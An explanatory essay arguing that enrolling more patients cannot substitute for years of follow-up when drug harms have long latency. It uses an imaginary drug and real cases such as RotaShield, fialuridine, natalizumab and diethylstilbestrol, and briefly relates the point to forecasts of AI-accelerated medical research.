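# Why treating more people at once cannot replace years of safety follow-up

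## The argument and the terms it uses

Researchers learn what harm a medical treatment does mainly by giving it to people and recording what happens to them afterwards. They can collect more data by treating more people or by observing each person for longer. The two are nearly interchangeable for a harm that occurs at a steady rate. The argument is that they are not interchangeable for a harm that takes years to develop, because a study that ends too early will miss it, however many patients it includes.

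Lorvane is an imaginary daily tablet for high blood pressure. It destroys much of the liver within three months in one person in 50,000, and it causes bladder cancer in one person in 25, but never sooner than eight years after the first tablet. In one study, a million people take Lorvane for a year, and in another, a thousand people take it for ten years.

The million-person study should find about 20 cases of the liver injury. It will find none of the cancers that Lorvane causes, although 40,000 of its participants will eventually develop one. The thousand-person study will almost certainly miss the liver injury, since it has about a one-in-fifty chance of including a case. By its tenth year, though, it could well include ten of the cancers.

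The same contrast appears in a table in *Clinical Therapeutics and the Recognition of Drug-Induced Disease*, an archived training page from the US Food and Drug Administration. The table describes rare effects as "very difficult to detect" in trials of 3,000 to 4,000 people, and effects with a long latency as "impossible to detect" in short trials. Recruiting ten times as many people would make Lorvane's liver injury easier to find, but not its cancer.

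### The terms

Exposure means receiving the treatment or agent whose harms are in question. Follow-up, written t, is how long researchers have observed a person since exposure began. A patient who stopped taking Lorvane after six months but still sees the study's doctors in year ten has ten years of follow-up.

The length of follow-up is the time each person is observed, which can be much shorter than the research programme. A new drug may go through seven or more years of human testing before approval, but Resnik (2007) points out in *Beyond post-marketing research and MedWatch* that those years consist of separate trials, and even the late-stage ones usually last a couple of years at most. Seven years of testing may therefore include nobody who was followed for three years. An international guideline, ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), accepts even shorter follow-up for drugs that people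 will take long-term for conditions that do not threaten their lives. It anticipates about 1,500 people on the drug in total, and considers 300 to 600 people treated for six months usually adequate and 100 treated for a year acceptable.

Latency is the time from first exposure until doctors can detect the resulting harm. It varies between people, and the minimum latency, L, is the shortest it can be for anyone. For Lorvane's cancer, L is eight years. The exposure can be shorter than the latency. Resnik's examples include lung cancer in people who have smoked for decades, but also mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear many years after someone breathed in asbestos on a single construction job.

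The looser phrase "long-term side effect" covers more than this. It has no official definition, according to *Long-term safety of medicinal products*, a concept note from CIOMS, an international council that writes guidance on drug safety. People use it for harms with a long latency, but also for harms that persist for months or years and harms that occur after a patient stops the drug. A rash that begins on day two and lasts a decade is long-term in the second sense, but a short trial would find it because its latency is only two days.

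The susceptible share, p, is the fraction of exposed people who will eventually suffer the harm. For Lorvane's cancer it is 4%. The latency distribution, F(t), is the fraction of those susceptible people whose harm has appeared by time t. Suppose F(t) for Lorvane's cancer is zero up to eight years, 25% at ten years, 70% at fifteen and 100% at twenty-five.

Cumulative incidence is the share of a whole group that has had the harm by a given time. Epidemiologists also call it risk, and it has no meaning unless the period is stated. Rothman (2002), in *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*, imagines a newspaper report that 60-year-old women have a 2% risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. That figure would be far too high for the next week and too low for the rest of their lives. The cumulative incidence of Lorvane's cancer is zero at one year, 1% at ten years and 4% at twenty-five.

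The hazard is the rate at which a harm occurs at a given moment among those still free of it. Rothman, who calls it the "incidence rate", compares it to the speed of a car, which a driver can read in kilometres per hour without driving for an hour. Like speed, the hazard can change over time. The hazard of liver injury caused by Lorvane is positive for the first three months and then falls to zero, while the hazard of cancer caused by the drug stays at zero for eight years and then begins to rise.

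Researchers usually measure a hazard by dividing cases by person-years. A person-year is one person observed for one year, so ten people for one year and one person for ten years both count as ten. CTSpedia's *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time*, a page on a wiki about clinical research methods, gives the example of two deaths among two people followed for 50 years each, which yield the same rate as two deaths among 100 people followed for one year. The two are equivalent only if the rate is constant, and the rate of Lorvane's cancer is not. Ten cases in the thousand-person study's 10,000 person-years average one per 1,000, which is too high for each of the first eight years and about five times too low for the last two. The million-person study has a hundred times as many person-years, but they all come from the first year of follow-up, so they cannot show the higher rate in years nine and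 ten.

People who never took Lorvane also get bladder cancer, at a rate called the background rate, assumed here to be 20 cases per 100,000 person-years. The million-person study would then record about 200 bladder cancers in its year, none of them due to the drug. The thousand-person study would record about 12 in ten years, compared with the two expected from the background rate alone. An individual tumour may not show whether the drug caused it, so researchers have to compare totals. For this reason the ICH guideline points to trials with a placebo group, which let researchers measure the background rate directly in the same kind of patient.

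The last term, censoring, means that observation of a person ends before the harm has occurred, so whether it would have occurred later is unknown. A Lorvane patient may move abroad in year six, or die in a car crash in year four. Censoring is a bigger problem in long studies than in short ones, and researchers could not reasonably ignore it over 30 years. Rothman notes that they could in the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine, which followed hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren for one year, because so few of the children died of other causes.

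A study also censors everyone who is still well when it closes. In the million-person study that means nearly everybody, including all 40,000 people who will later develop cancer because of Lorvane. At that point, their records look just like those of people the drug will never harm. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, call the two groups "observationally indistinguishable" when follow-up is too short.

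### The formula

If N people start a treatment together, the number whom it will have harmed by time t is, on average:

expected cases by time t = N × p × F(t)

To have suffered the harm by time t, a person must be susceptible, which has probability p, and have a latency no longer than t, which has probability F(t) among the susceptible. The chance for one person is therefore pF(t), and the expected count in a group of N people is NpF(t). *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) derives the product pF(t) in this way for cancer patients, some of whom will relapse and some of whom never will. The paper writes F<sub>u</sub>(t) for the latency distribution and uses F(t) for the product of p and F<sub>u</sub>(t).

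The formula counts only cases that the treatment causes, on top of the background. It also assumes that everyone stays alive and under observation, so a real study would find somewhat fewer. For Lorvane's liver injury in the large study it gives 1,000,000 × 0.00002 × 1, or 20 cases. For the cancer it gives these figures:

| Years since first tablet | F(t) | Expected cases among 1,000 people | Expected cases among 1,000,000 people |
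|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 25% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 15 | 70% | 28 | 28,000 |
| 25 | 100% | 40 | 40,000 |

Most of these numbers are averages, and a real group of 1,000 might have seven cases at ten years, or fourteen. The zeros are exact, because while F(t) is zero, no group of any size has any cases. *E-Synthesis* (De Pretis, Landes and Osimani, 2019), which presents a method for judging whether a drug causes a suspected harm, accordingly treats the size and the duration of a study as separate inputs. A larger sample makes it less likely that a result is due to chance. A short study systematically misses late harms, so its errors all favour finding the drug safe.

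N has to be the number of people who started the drug at the same time. Once a drug is on sale, patients start on different dates, so time has to be counted separately for each group. Suppose Lorvane has a million users today, of whom 1,000 began ten years ago and 999,000 began last year. The earlier group has had about ten cancers from the drug and the later group none, so the total is about ten, and the figure of a million users is nearly irrelevant to it. Epidemiologists do a more detailed version of this sum for AIDS, which typically appears years after infection with HIV. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* gives the number of new AIDS cases at time t as ∫ I(s) f(t − s) ds, where I(s) is the rate of new infections at an earlier time s and f is the probability density of the incubation period. Each past batch of infections contributes according to how long ago it happened.

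### The argument

The argument bears on forecasts of a fast AI takeoff, meaning a rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability within months or a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" only for minutes to days and called months to years "moderate". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers a case in which AI speeds up AI research tenfold, so that each year brings as much progress as humans alone would make in ten. Some forecasters expect a similar speedup in medicine. If the argument below is sound, a world two years into such a takeoff could have many new treatments but no patient with more than two years of follow-up on any of them.

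Lines 1, 2 and 4 are claims about the world, and lines 3 and 5 are inferred from them. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject one of those three claims or find the substitute that line 5 allows for.

1. Some treatments cause harms that nobody can detect until a time L after exposure. Lorvane's cancer is a harm of this sort and its liver injury is not.

2. Adding people who start together adds observations only of the time elapsed so far. One year after a million people begin taking Lorvane, the millionth patient has had a year of it, and so has the first. The study contains a million records of year one and no record of year two.

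3. So before L, no number of people reveals the harm. In the formula F(t) is still zero, and multiplying zero by a larger N leaves it at zero.

4. AI can multiply experiments and participants, but it does not make human bodies develop disease faster. AI systems might design the Lorvane trial in an afternoon, find a million volunteers in a week and analyse each day's results overnight. The first cancers would still appear no sooner than year eight.

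5. So the wait remains, unless something else supplies the missing information. For Lorvane that might be an early change in the bladder that reliably precedes the cancer, or the medical records of people who took a closely related drug twenty years ago.

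## What more people can reveal: rare harms that appear early

Lorvane's liver injury appears within three months of the first tablet or not at all. F(t) is therefore 1 at three months, and the number of cases depends only on how many people took the drug. A study of such a harm can be short if it is large enough, and the required size is easy to calculate.

### The chance of seeing a case

Suppose n people take a drug and each has a probability p of an early harm. One person escapes it with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent of one another, everyone escapes with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so:

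chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Researchers often find no cases of a harm in a study of n people and want to know how large the risk could still be. They usually rule out any risk that would have given the study more than a 95% chance of including a case. The highest remaining risk, p, is the solution of (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

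Under the rule of three, an event that has happened to none of n patients has a risk of no more than 3 in n, with 95% confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stated the rule in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the surgeons had reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on that risk was still between 0.4% and 12%, depending on the series.

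| People treated, none harmed | 95% upper limit on the risk | Chance that a group this size includes a case of Lorvane's liver injury |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 45% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | almost 100% |

When most new drugs reach the market, the number of people who have taken them falls in the upper half of this table. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) covers drugs that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. Excluding drugs for rare diseases, a median of 1,708 people had taken each drug before its approval. If none of those 1,708 people suffered a particular harm, its risk could still be as high as about 1 in 570.

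The limit applies only to the period of observation. If bladder cancer never occurred without Lorvane, the million-person study would find no cases in its one year, and the rule would put the risk below 3 in a million. That is correct for the first year, but the lifetime risk is 1 in 25.

The limit is also not a best estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which radiologists try a new contrast agent (a substance that makes tissues show up on scans) on 167 patients and see no serious reactions. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler and his co-authors instead assume that the new agent probably resembles the old one, then update that assumption with the results from the 167 patients, which gives a 95% limit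 of 0.11%. This is reasonable when a similar treatment has a long record, but the lower figure depends heavily on the assumed resemblance, and a new kind of treatment may have nothing similar to compare it with.

### Telling a harm from the background

One case is convincing only if the illness almost never occurs without the drug. Otherwise researchers have to show that there are more cases than usual. If a share b of people would get the illness in the same period without the drug, and the drug causes it in a further share p, a treated group of n people will have about nb background cases and np cases due to the drug. The background count typically varies by chance by about √(nb). As the group grows, the cases due to the drug increase in proportion to n and the chance variation only in proportion to √n, so in a large enough group the drug's cases will clearly exceed the chance variation.

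For a trial that assigns equal numbers to the drug and a placebo, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

n ≈ 7.84 × (2b + p) / p²

Suppose a drug causes an illness in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it. If the illness never occurs without the drug, treating 30,000 people gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the illness also strikes 1 in 10,000 untreated people, a trial needs about 235,000 people in each group to meet two common standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real harm. If the rate among untreated people is 1 in 1,000, the trial needs 1.6 million per group, and at 1 in 100 it needs about 16 million.

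The formula agrees to within 1% with a table of sample sizes from Duijnhoven and colleagues. In their table, a trial needs 14,707 people per group to detect that a drug raises the risk of an illness from 2 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. It needs 23,511 per group if the drug raises the risk from 10 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000, even though the second drug harms slightly more people. They also give the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. One analysis estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. About 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had heart attacks, so confirming the increase in a single trial would take roughly 30,000 patients per group.

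An early harm is easier to detect because b depends on how long researchers count cases. If the harm always appears within a week of a dose, they can ignore illness at any other time, which cuts b to about a fiftieth of its yearly value.

### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children, and in the late 1990s it killed about 600,000 of them a year worldwide. In August 1998, Wyeth's RotaShield became the first rotavirus vaccine on the US market. It turned out to cause intussusception, in which one segment of the bowel slides inside another and blocks it. The condition can be dangerous without surgery or an enema to unfold the bowel.

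Unvaccinated infants also get intussusception. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 1999) gives a background rate in New York of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, or about one case per 100,000 infants per week.

Trials had hinted at the risk before licensing. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines recorded five cases of intussusception among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who received a placebo. If the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still occur in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time. All five followed a second or third dose, whereas later studies found most of the added risk after the first, so some may have been coincidence. Only about 7,000 infants in the trials had received RotaShield.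 At the risk researchers later measured, it would have caused about one case among them, which could not have been distinguished from cases that occur without the vaccine. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible side effect, and CDC's advisers asked for monitoring.

Mass use of the rotavirus vaccine revealed the risk of intussusception within about a year. By June 1999, US infants had received an estimated 1.5 million doses. The national reporting system for vaccine side effects received its first report of intussusception after this vaccine in December 1998, and had 15 by early July 1999. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004) notes that the system had received only four such reports for all other vaccines in the previous eight years.

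The 15 reported cases still did not prove that the vaccine caused intussusception. With 1.5 million doses given, CDC expected 14 to 16 infants to develop it by chance in the week after a dose, and only 12 of the reported cases had begun within a week. But doctors do not report every case (a later estimate was that they reported about half), and all 12 infants fell ill between three and seven days after a dose, whereas cases arising by chance would have been spread more evenly over the week.

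CDC then looked for a comparison group. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times that in unvaccinated infants, after adjustment for age. That estimate rested on a single case, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had three cases within a week of a dose, which gave a similar rate. On 16 July 1999, ten and a half months after licensing, CDC recommended suspending the vaccine without waiting for a statistically significant result.

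Two larger studies confirmed the harm. One compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not, and the other used the records of 463,277 children, of whom 56,253 had received RotaShield. Three to seven days after the first dose, the risk was 37 times the usual level in the first study and 30 times in the second. Three weeks after a dose, the risk was no longer raised. The CDC estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. In October, its advisory committee withdrew the recommendation and Wyeth took RotaShield off the market.

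### The trials of later vaccines

Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show before licensing that it did not carry the same risk. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) describe the trial's design in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. They planned for at least 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo, and counted cases for 42 days after each of three doses. Even at that size, they expected only eight cases if the vaccine was harmless. That was too few to rule out a small increase in risk, so they aimed to rule out a tenfold one. After each confirmed case, an independent board learned whether the infant had received vaccine or placebo, and it could stop the trial if too many cases were in the vaccine group. In simulations, a vaccine as risky as RotaShield triggered this stopping rule 85% to 91% of the time.

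The trial eventually enrolled about 70,000 infants. Vesikari, Matson and colleagues (2006), in *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine*, reported six cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 on placebo. The confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.4 to 6.4. A trial of a third vaccine, Rotarix, enrolled 63,225 infants. *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (2006) reports six cases in the vaccine group and seven in the placebo group within 31 days of a dose.

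These results made a risk like RotaShield's unlikely, but they could not exclude a much smaller one. *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* reports that once the vaccines were in general use, studies in several countries found an increased risk with both. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, puts the increase at 1 to 7 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated children in the developed world. For RotaTeq in the United States, *Rotavirus vaccine associated with increased risk of intussusception* (Dinh and Bishara, 2014) gives 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 in the week after the first dose.

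At that rate, RotaTeq would have caused about half a case in its own trial. With a background of one case per 100,000 infants per week, the formula above gives a required size of some 1.2 million infants in each group, which only routine vaccination could supply. Even pooled, the trials fall far short. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 of them, with 200,594 participants, and found 37 cases in each group. If the risk in those trials was 1 to 7 per 100,000, the vaccines caused between one and seven of the cases, while the difference between two groups of that size typically varies by about nine cases through chance alone.

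### How much calendar time this can save

For intussusception, F(t) is close to 1 three weeks after the last dose, so after that only a larger N is needed. Treating more people in parallel therefore shortens the calendar time needed to find this harm. A clinic that vaccinated 1,000 infants a year would have taken about 56 years to reach the 56,253 in the records study, whereas the whole country reached that number in months.

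Faster recruitment could shorten trials too. The RotaTeq trial lasted four years, but its main safety question required only 14 to 26 weeks per infant, because the three doses were four to ten weeks apart and follow-up for that question ended 42 days after the last. Most of the remaining time went on enrolling infants at over 500 sites and taking them through the trial. AI systems could plausibly do much of that work, such as finding eligible families, scheduling visits and making the follow-up calls on days 7, 14 and 42. Parents would still have to consent and nurses give the doses, but in principle the same trial could finish in well under a year.

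But enrolling everyone on the same day would be a mistake. The monitoring board could stop the RotaTeq trial early only because most infants had not yet been vaccinated when the first cases came in. If a harm appears within about a week, starting participants in batches a few weeks apart could keep most of this protection.

Once a treatment is in general use, the main obstacle to detecting a rare harm is often that nobody connects the cases with the treatment. Finland gave the influenza vaccine Pandemrix to 688,566 children and teenagers in 2009 and 2010. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* (Caster, Norén and Edwards, 2014) found only one report of narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, among them by mid-August 2010. Researchers later counted 46 cases in the population's records. Software that reads hospital records as doctors write them, and checks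 each possible case against vaccination records, would not depend on someone suspecting the vaccine and filing a report.

Among the first 100,000 infants to receive RotaShield, the vaccine should have caused 10 to 20 cases of intussusception, nearly all within two weeks of a dose. About two cases would have occurred in that period without the vaccine. Complete and current records would have made the excess obvious. Since the United States used an average of more than 160,000 doses a month, the alarm could probably have come several months before July 1999.

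## What latency is and why the body imposes it

RotaShield caused bowel obstruction within days of a dose, so each new group of vaccinated infants added evidence almost immediately. The case for long follow-up rests on the claim that some other harms stay undetectable for much longer. How true that is depends on what happens in the body between the first dose and the diagnosis.

### Induction period and latent period

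In *Some Problems in Dose-Response Estimation in Cancer Epidemiology*, Peto complained that researchers used the word "latency" in at least four different senses and misread their data as a result. Kenneth Rothman drew a distinction in 1981 that removes much of the confusion. The induction period runs from exposure until the disease begins, and the latent period runs from then until someone can detect it. Latency is the sum of the two. Gerstman (2011), in *Causal Concepts*, uses Rothman's name for this sum, the "empirical induction period".

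A disease can begin long after exposure because a drug is rarely its only cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of a person whose head injury permanently upsets their balance. Many years later, the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice both contributed, and the hip broke when the last cause was in place. The induction period is therefore many years for the head injury and about a second for the ice. If a drug supplies one of the early causes of a disease, the patient stays well until the others follow, which might include an infection, a chance mutation or simply growing older.

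Better tests can shorten only the latent period. A tumour starting from one cell takes about 30 doublings to reach a billion cells, or roughly a centimetre across. If it doubles every 100 days, that takes about eight years. A scan that found it at a millimetre across, after 20 doublings, would bring the diagnosis forward by nearly three years. But no scan could find the tumour before its first cell became cancerous. A test might detect an earlier change that makes cancer likely, but that would be a prediction of the disease and could be wrong.

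Researchers usually cannot tell how latency divides between the two periods, so it is hard to predict how much time a better test would save. *In search of induction and latency periods*, which looks for links between bladder cancer and where patients used to live, treats both periods as unobservable and tries a range of values for each.

### The shortest latency and the spread

Latencies can differ widely even after a single event. Gerstman notes that leukaemia caused by the Hiroshima bomb appeared from two to more than twelve years later. He attributes such variation to the dose, people's resistance and whether the other factors the disease needs are present. Nobody knows the exact shape of the latency distribution for cancers in general. According to *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use* (2026), older research suggests a log-normal curve,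 in which more than half of latencies are below the average and a few are very long.

The minimum latency, L, determines when a study can find its first case, and the spread determines how much of the harm is still to come at that point. When the first of Lorvane's cancers appears, just after year eight, nearly all the others have yet to appear, and at ten years 75% of them still haven't.

Treating more people brings the first case forward a little, but never to before L. The million-person Lorvane study includes 40,000 people who will eventually get the cancer, and at least one of them will probably have a latency very close to eight years. The thousand-person study includes only 40 such people, so its first case may come some months later.

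Nobody knows L in advance for a new treatment. Even after the first cases appear, how much L varies from person to person remains uncertain. This is one reason scientists found it so hard to forecast the epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease.

### Where the delay comes from

The CIOMS concept note of September 2025 says that long-term adverse reactions "share few common features". It lists eleven kinds of mechanism, from hormonal disruption to changes in gut bacteria. At a meeting that December, the CIOMS working group on the subject agreed to define long exposure, long latency and the other meanings of "long-term" separately (CIOMS, 2026). The group was still drafting its guidance in June 2026 (CIOMS, 2026).

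Long exposure and long latency call for different studies. If a harm develops only after five years of taking a tablet, researchers will never find it in people who took the tablet for one year, no matter how long the follow-up lasts. But if a single dose causes a harm that takes five years to appear, researchers can find it in those same people by following them for long enough.

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, builds up in the lungs over months or years of daily use and can scar them. The body takes about eight weeks to clear half of the amiodarone it holds, so on a fixed daily dose the amount in the body rises slowly until each day's loss equals each day's dose. In a simple model, it reaches about 30% of that plateau after four weeks, 50% after eight weeks and 99% after a year. A four-week trial would therefore test the drug at less than a third of the amount that eventually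 builds up.

A drug's damage can also build up over time. Amiodarone blocks enzymes that lung cells use to break down certain fats. The fats collect inside the cells, the lung becomes inflamed, and scar tissue can gradually replace the elastic tissue that breathing depends on. Doctors often shorten the first stage by giving larger doses of this drug in the early weeks, but scarring still takes time.

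Some side effects may appear late because the body adapts slowly to a drug. Antipsychotic drugs block receptors for dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another. The brain may compensate by making more receptors or more sensitive ones. Normal amounts of dopamine then produce an exaggerated response, and the patient develops involuntary movements, often of the tongue and face, called tardive dyskinesia. This usually takes months or years of treatment. The explanation is probably incomplete, because in animals the extra receptors appear within weeks, much sooner than the movements do in patients.

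The drug that causes tardive dyskinesia can also prolong its latent period. While the drug blocks enough receptors, it suppresses the movements it has caused, so they may appear only when the patient reduces the dose or stops taking it. A trial that kept everyone on a full dose could miss them.

Cancer usually develops through several cell changes in sequence. Berenblum and Shubik's *A New, Quantitative, Approach to the Study of the Stages* concluded from experiments on mouse skin in the 1940s that a carcinogen first turns a few normal cells into latent tumour cells. These lie dormant among healthy cells until something stimulates them to grow into visible warts. Later research showed that most human cancers need several genetic changes in the same line of cells.

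When a tumour needs several changes to form, early cases are very unlikely. Suppose a drug causes the first change at once and each later change happens at random, after an average wait of five years. If only one more change is needed, about 18% of susceptible patients will have it within a year. If three more are needed, one after another, only about 0.1% will have all three within a year, although 58% will within 15 years. The tumour then has to grow to a detectable size, which adds a firmer minimum delay because cells can divide only so fast.

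The delay also depends on which change the drug causes. A drug that causes the last change could produce cancers much sooner in people who already have the others.

Some harms stay hidden until the patient reaches a later stage of life. If a drug given to newborn girls destroyed most of the eggs in their ovaries, the girls would seem healthy until they failed to reach puberty or tried to have children. In women of 25, the same damage might show within months, so researchers could avoid the wait by studying adults, provided that adults are vulnerable to the drug in the same way. Members of the CIOMS group noted that treatments given early in life may require monitoring into adulthood, and possibly monitoring of the patients' own children.

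### Fialuridine

In 1993, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health began giving 15 patients a planned 24-week course of fialuridine, an experimental drug for chronic hepatitis B. Earlier trials had given the drug to several dozen people for two or four weeks. Those trials had shown that it strongly suppressed the virus, but not that it could destroy the liver.

In the thirteenth week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure and a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in the blood, McKenzie and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1995. The doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but several other patients continued to get worse. Seven of the 15 had severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

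The probable cause was damage to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Fialuridine stops the virus from copying itself because it resembles a building block of DNA. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and the drug can get into that too. A liver cell can run for weeks on the mitochondria it already has. As these fail, fat and lactic acid accumulate, and eventually the liver stops working. The doctors tested patients' blood every week or two and still had no clear warning.

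The hazard cannot have been constant. If it had been, a risk of seven in 15 over 13 weeks would imply a risk of about 18% in the first four weeks, and a four-week trial of 20 people would have had a 98% chance of including at least one case. The earlier trials had not exposed the danger, so the hazard in the first month was probably close to zero. A four-week trial of 10,000 people could therefore easily have missed the danger that emerged among 15 people within three months.

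The fialuridine case supports the claim that some harms are undetectable at first, but the delay was only two or three months. Even a very fast research programme could wait that long. It would also need to keep observing patients after their last dose, because the damage continued after they stopped taking the drug.

### Natalizumab

Natalizumab is an antibody that treats multiple sclerosis by keeping immune cells out of the brain. It can also allow progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that kills about a quarter of the natalizumab patients who get it and disables many of the survivors. The JC virus, which causes PML, lives harmlessly in more than half of adults.

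The US Food and Drug Administration approved natalizumab in November 2004. According to *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*, it did so early, based on one-year results from two trials. The manufacturers withdrew the drug in February 2005, after the first cases of PML, and it returned in June 2006 with stronger warnings.

As patients stayed on natalizumab for longer, the number of cases more than doubled in under a year, while the number of patients grew by only a fifth. MDedge, a medical news site, gives the FDA's count from April 2011 as 102 cases among 82,732 patients. *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren et al., 2012) reports 212 cases among 99,571 patients by the end of February 2012. The risk was highest, at 11.1 per 1,000, in patients who had antibodies to the JC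 virus, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had been on natalizumab for 25 to 48 months.

Biogen's *Tysabri (Natalizumab) Healthcare Professional Guide* (2026) gives the risk for each year of treatment. These are its figures for patients with antibodies to the virus, in cases per 1,000 patients:

| Year of treatment | No earlier immunosuppressant | No earlier immunosuppressant, high antibody level | Earlier immunosuppressant |
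|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The first column adds up to nearly 18 cases per 1,000 over six years. That agrees with the cumulative risk of 1.7% in *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*. Symptoms began an average of 28 months after treatment started, according to *Progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, a diagnostic guide for neurologists.

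As in cancer, the delay seems to arise because several events have to occur first. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2025) explains that the virus must multiply, change genetically and infect the brain cells that insulate nerve fibres. The immune system must also fail to clear it. Natalizumab probably makes more than one of these events more likely, so the rising risk reflects long exposure as well as latency. A patient who stops after a year avoids most of the risk in the table, although doctors still have to watch for PML for about six months after the last dose.

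A larger one-year trial would have found this harm. About 55% of patients with multiple sclerosis have antibodies to the virus, so if a trial had given natalizumab to 100,000 patients for a year, the first row of the table implies at least five or six cases of PML. The disease is almost unknown in patients with multiple sclerosis who take no such drug, so even those few cases would have stood out. But the trial would have put the risk for antibody-positive patients at about one in 10,000, whereas in the sixth year of treatment it is about one in 170.

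With a harm like PML, a few cases can appear early, so there is no fixed time L before which detection is impossible. But early cases are rare and give little idea of how high the risk will become. Judging whether the drug was worth taking for six years still required patients who had taken it for about that long.

In patients taking natalizumab, an MRI scan can show PML before symptoms appear. This shortens the latent period, and patients diagnosed at that stage tend to do better. Biogen recommends a scan at least once a year and suggests one every three to six months for patients at higher risk. A blood test for antibodies to the virus that causes PML also shows who is susceptible. In Bloomgren's study, all 54 patients with PML who had given blood before their diagnosis had these antibodies. The test became useful only because enough patients had already developed PML for researchers to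 compare them with the rest.

By July 2025, 284,572 people had taken natalizumab, for an average of about four and a half years each, according to Biogen data that EMJ published. The overall incidence of PML fell from 4.08 per 1,000 patients in 2019 to 3.43 in February 2024, perhaps partly because doctors now use the antibody test to decide who should take the drug and for how long.

### Diethylstilbestrol

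Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, was first made in 1938. Doctors soon began prescribing it to prevent miscarriages and other complications of pregnancy. Estimates usually put the number of people exposed in the United States at 5 to 10 million, counting both the mothers and the children they were carrying.

DES did not work. *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011) reports that four clinical trials in the early 1950s found no evidence of benefit and that use then declined, but some doctors kept prescribing it for years. *Diethylstilbestrol*, a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency (IARC), reports that use peaked in 1946–50 at the Mayo Clinic but not until 1964 at a hospital in Wisconsin.

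In the late 1960s, doctors at a Boston hospital saw several young patients with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that normally affects elderly women. *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, 1971) compared eight patients, born between 1946 and 1951, with 32 women of similar age who did not have the cancer. The mothers of seven patients had taken DES early in pregnancy, and none of the other women's mothers had. Later in 1971, the FDA warned doctors not to prescribe DES to pregnant women.

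Exposed daughters developed the cancer between the ages of 10 and 30, according to the National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens, Fourteenth Edition*. Later estimates put a daughter's risk at about one in 1,000 by her mid-thirties. The report also found an increased risk of breast cancer in the mothers, which some studies suggest took 15 to 20 years to appear.

The usual explanation for the daughters' cancers is that DES altered cells in the developing vagina before birth, and the hormones of puberty may then have stimulated some of those cells to become cancerous. If so, most of the delay was induction period, and a five-year-old daughter did not yet have a cancer for any test to find.

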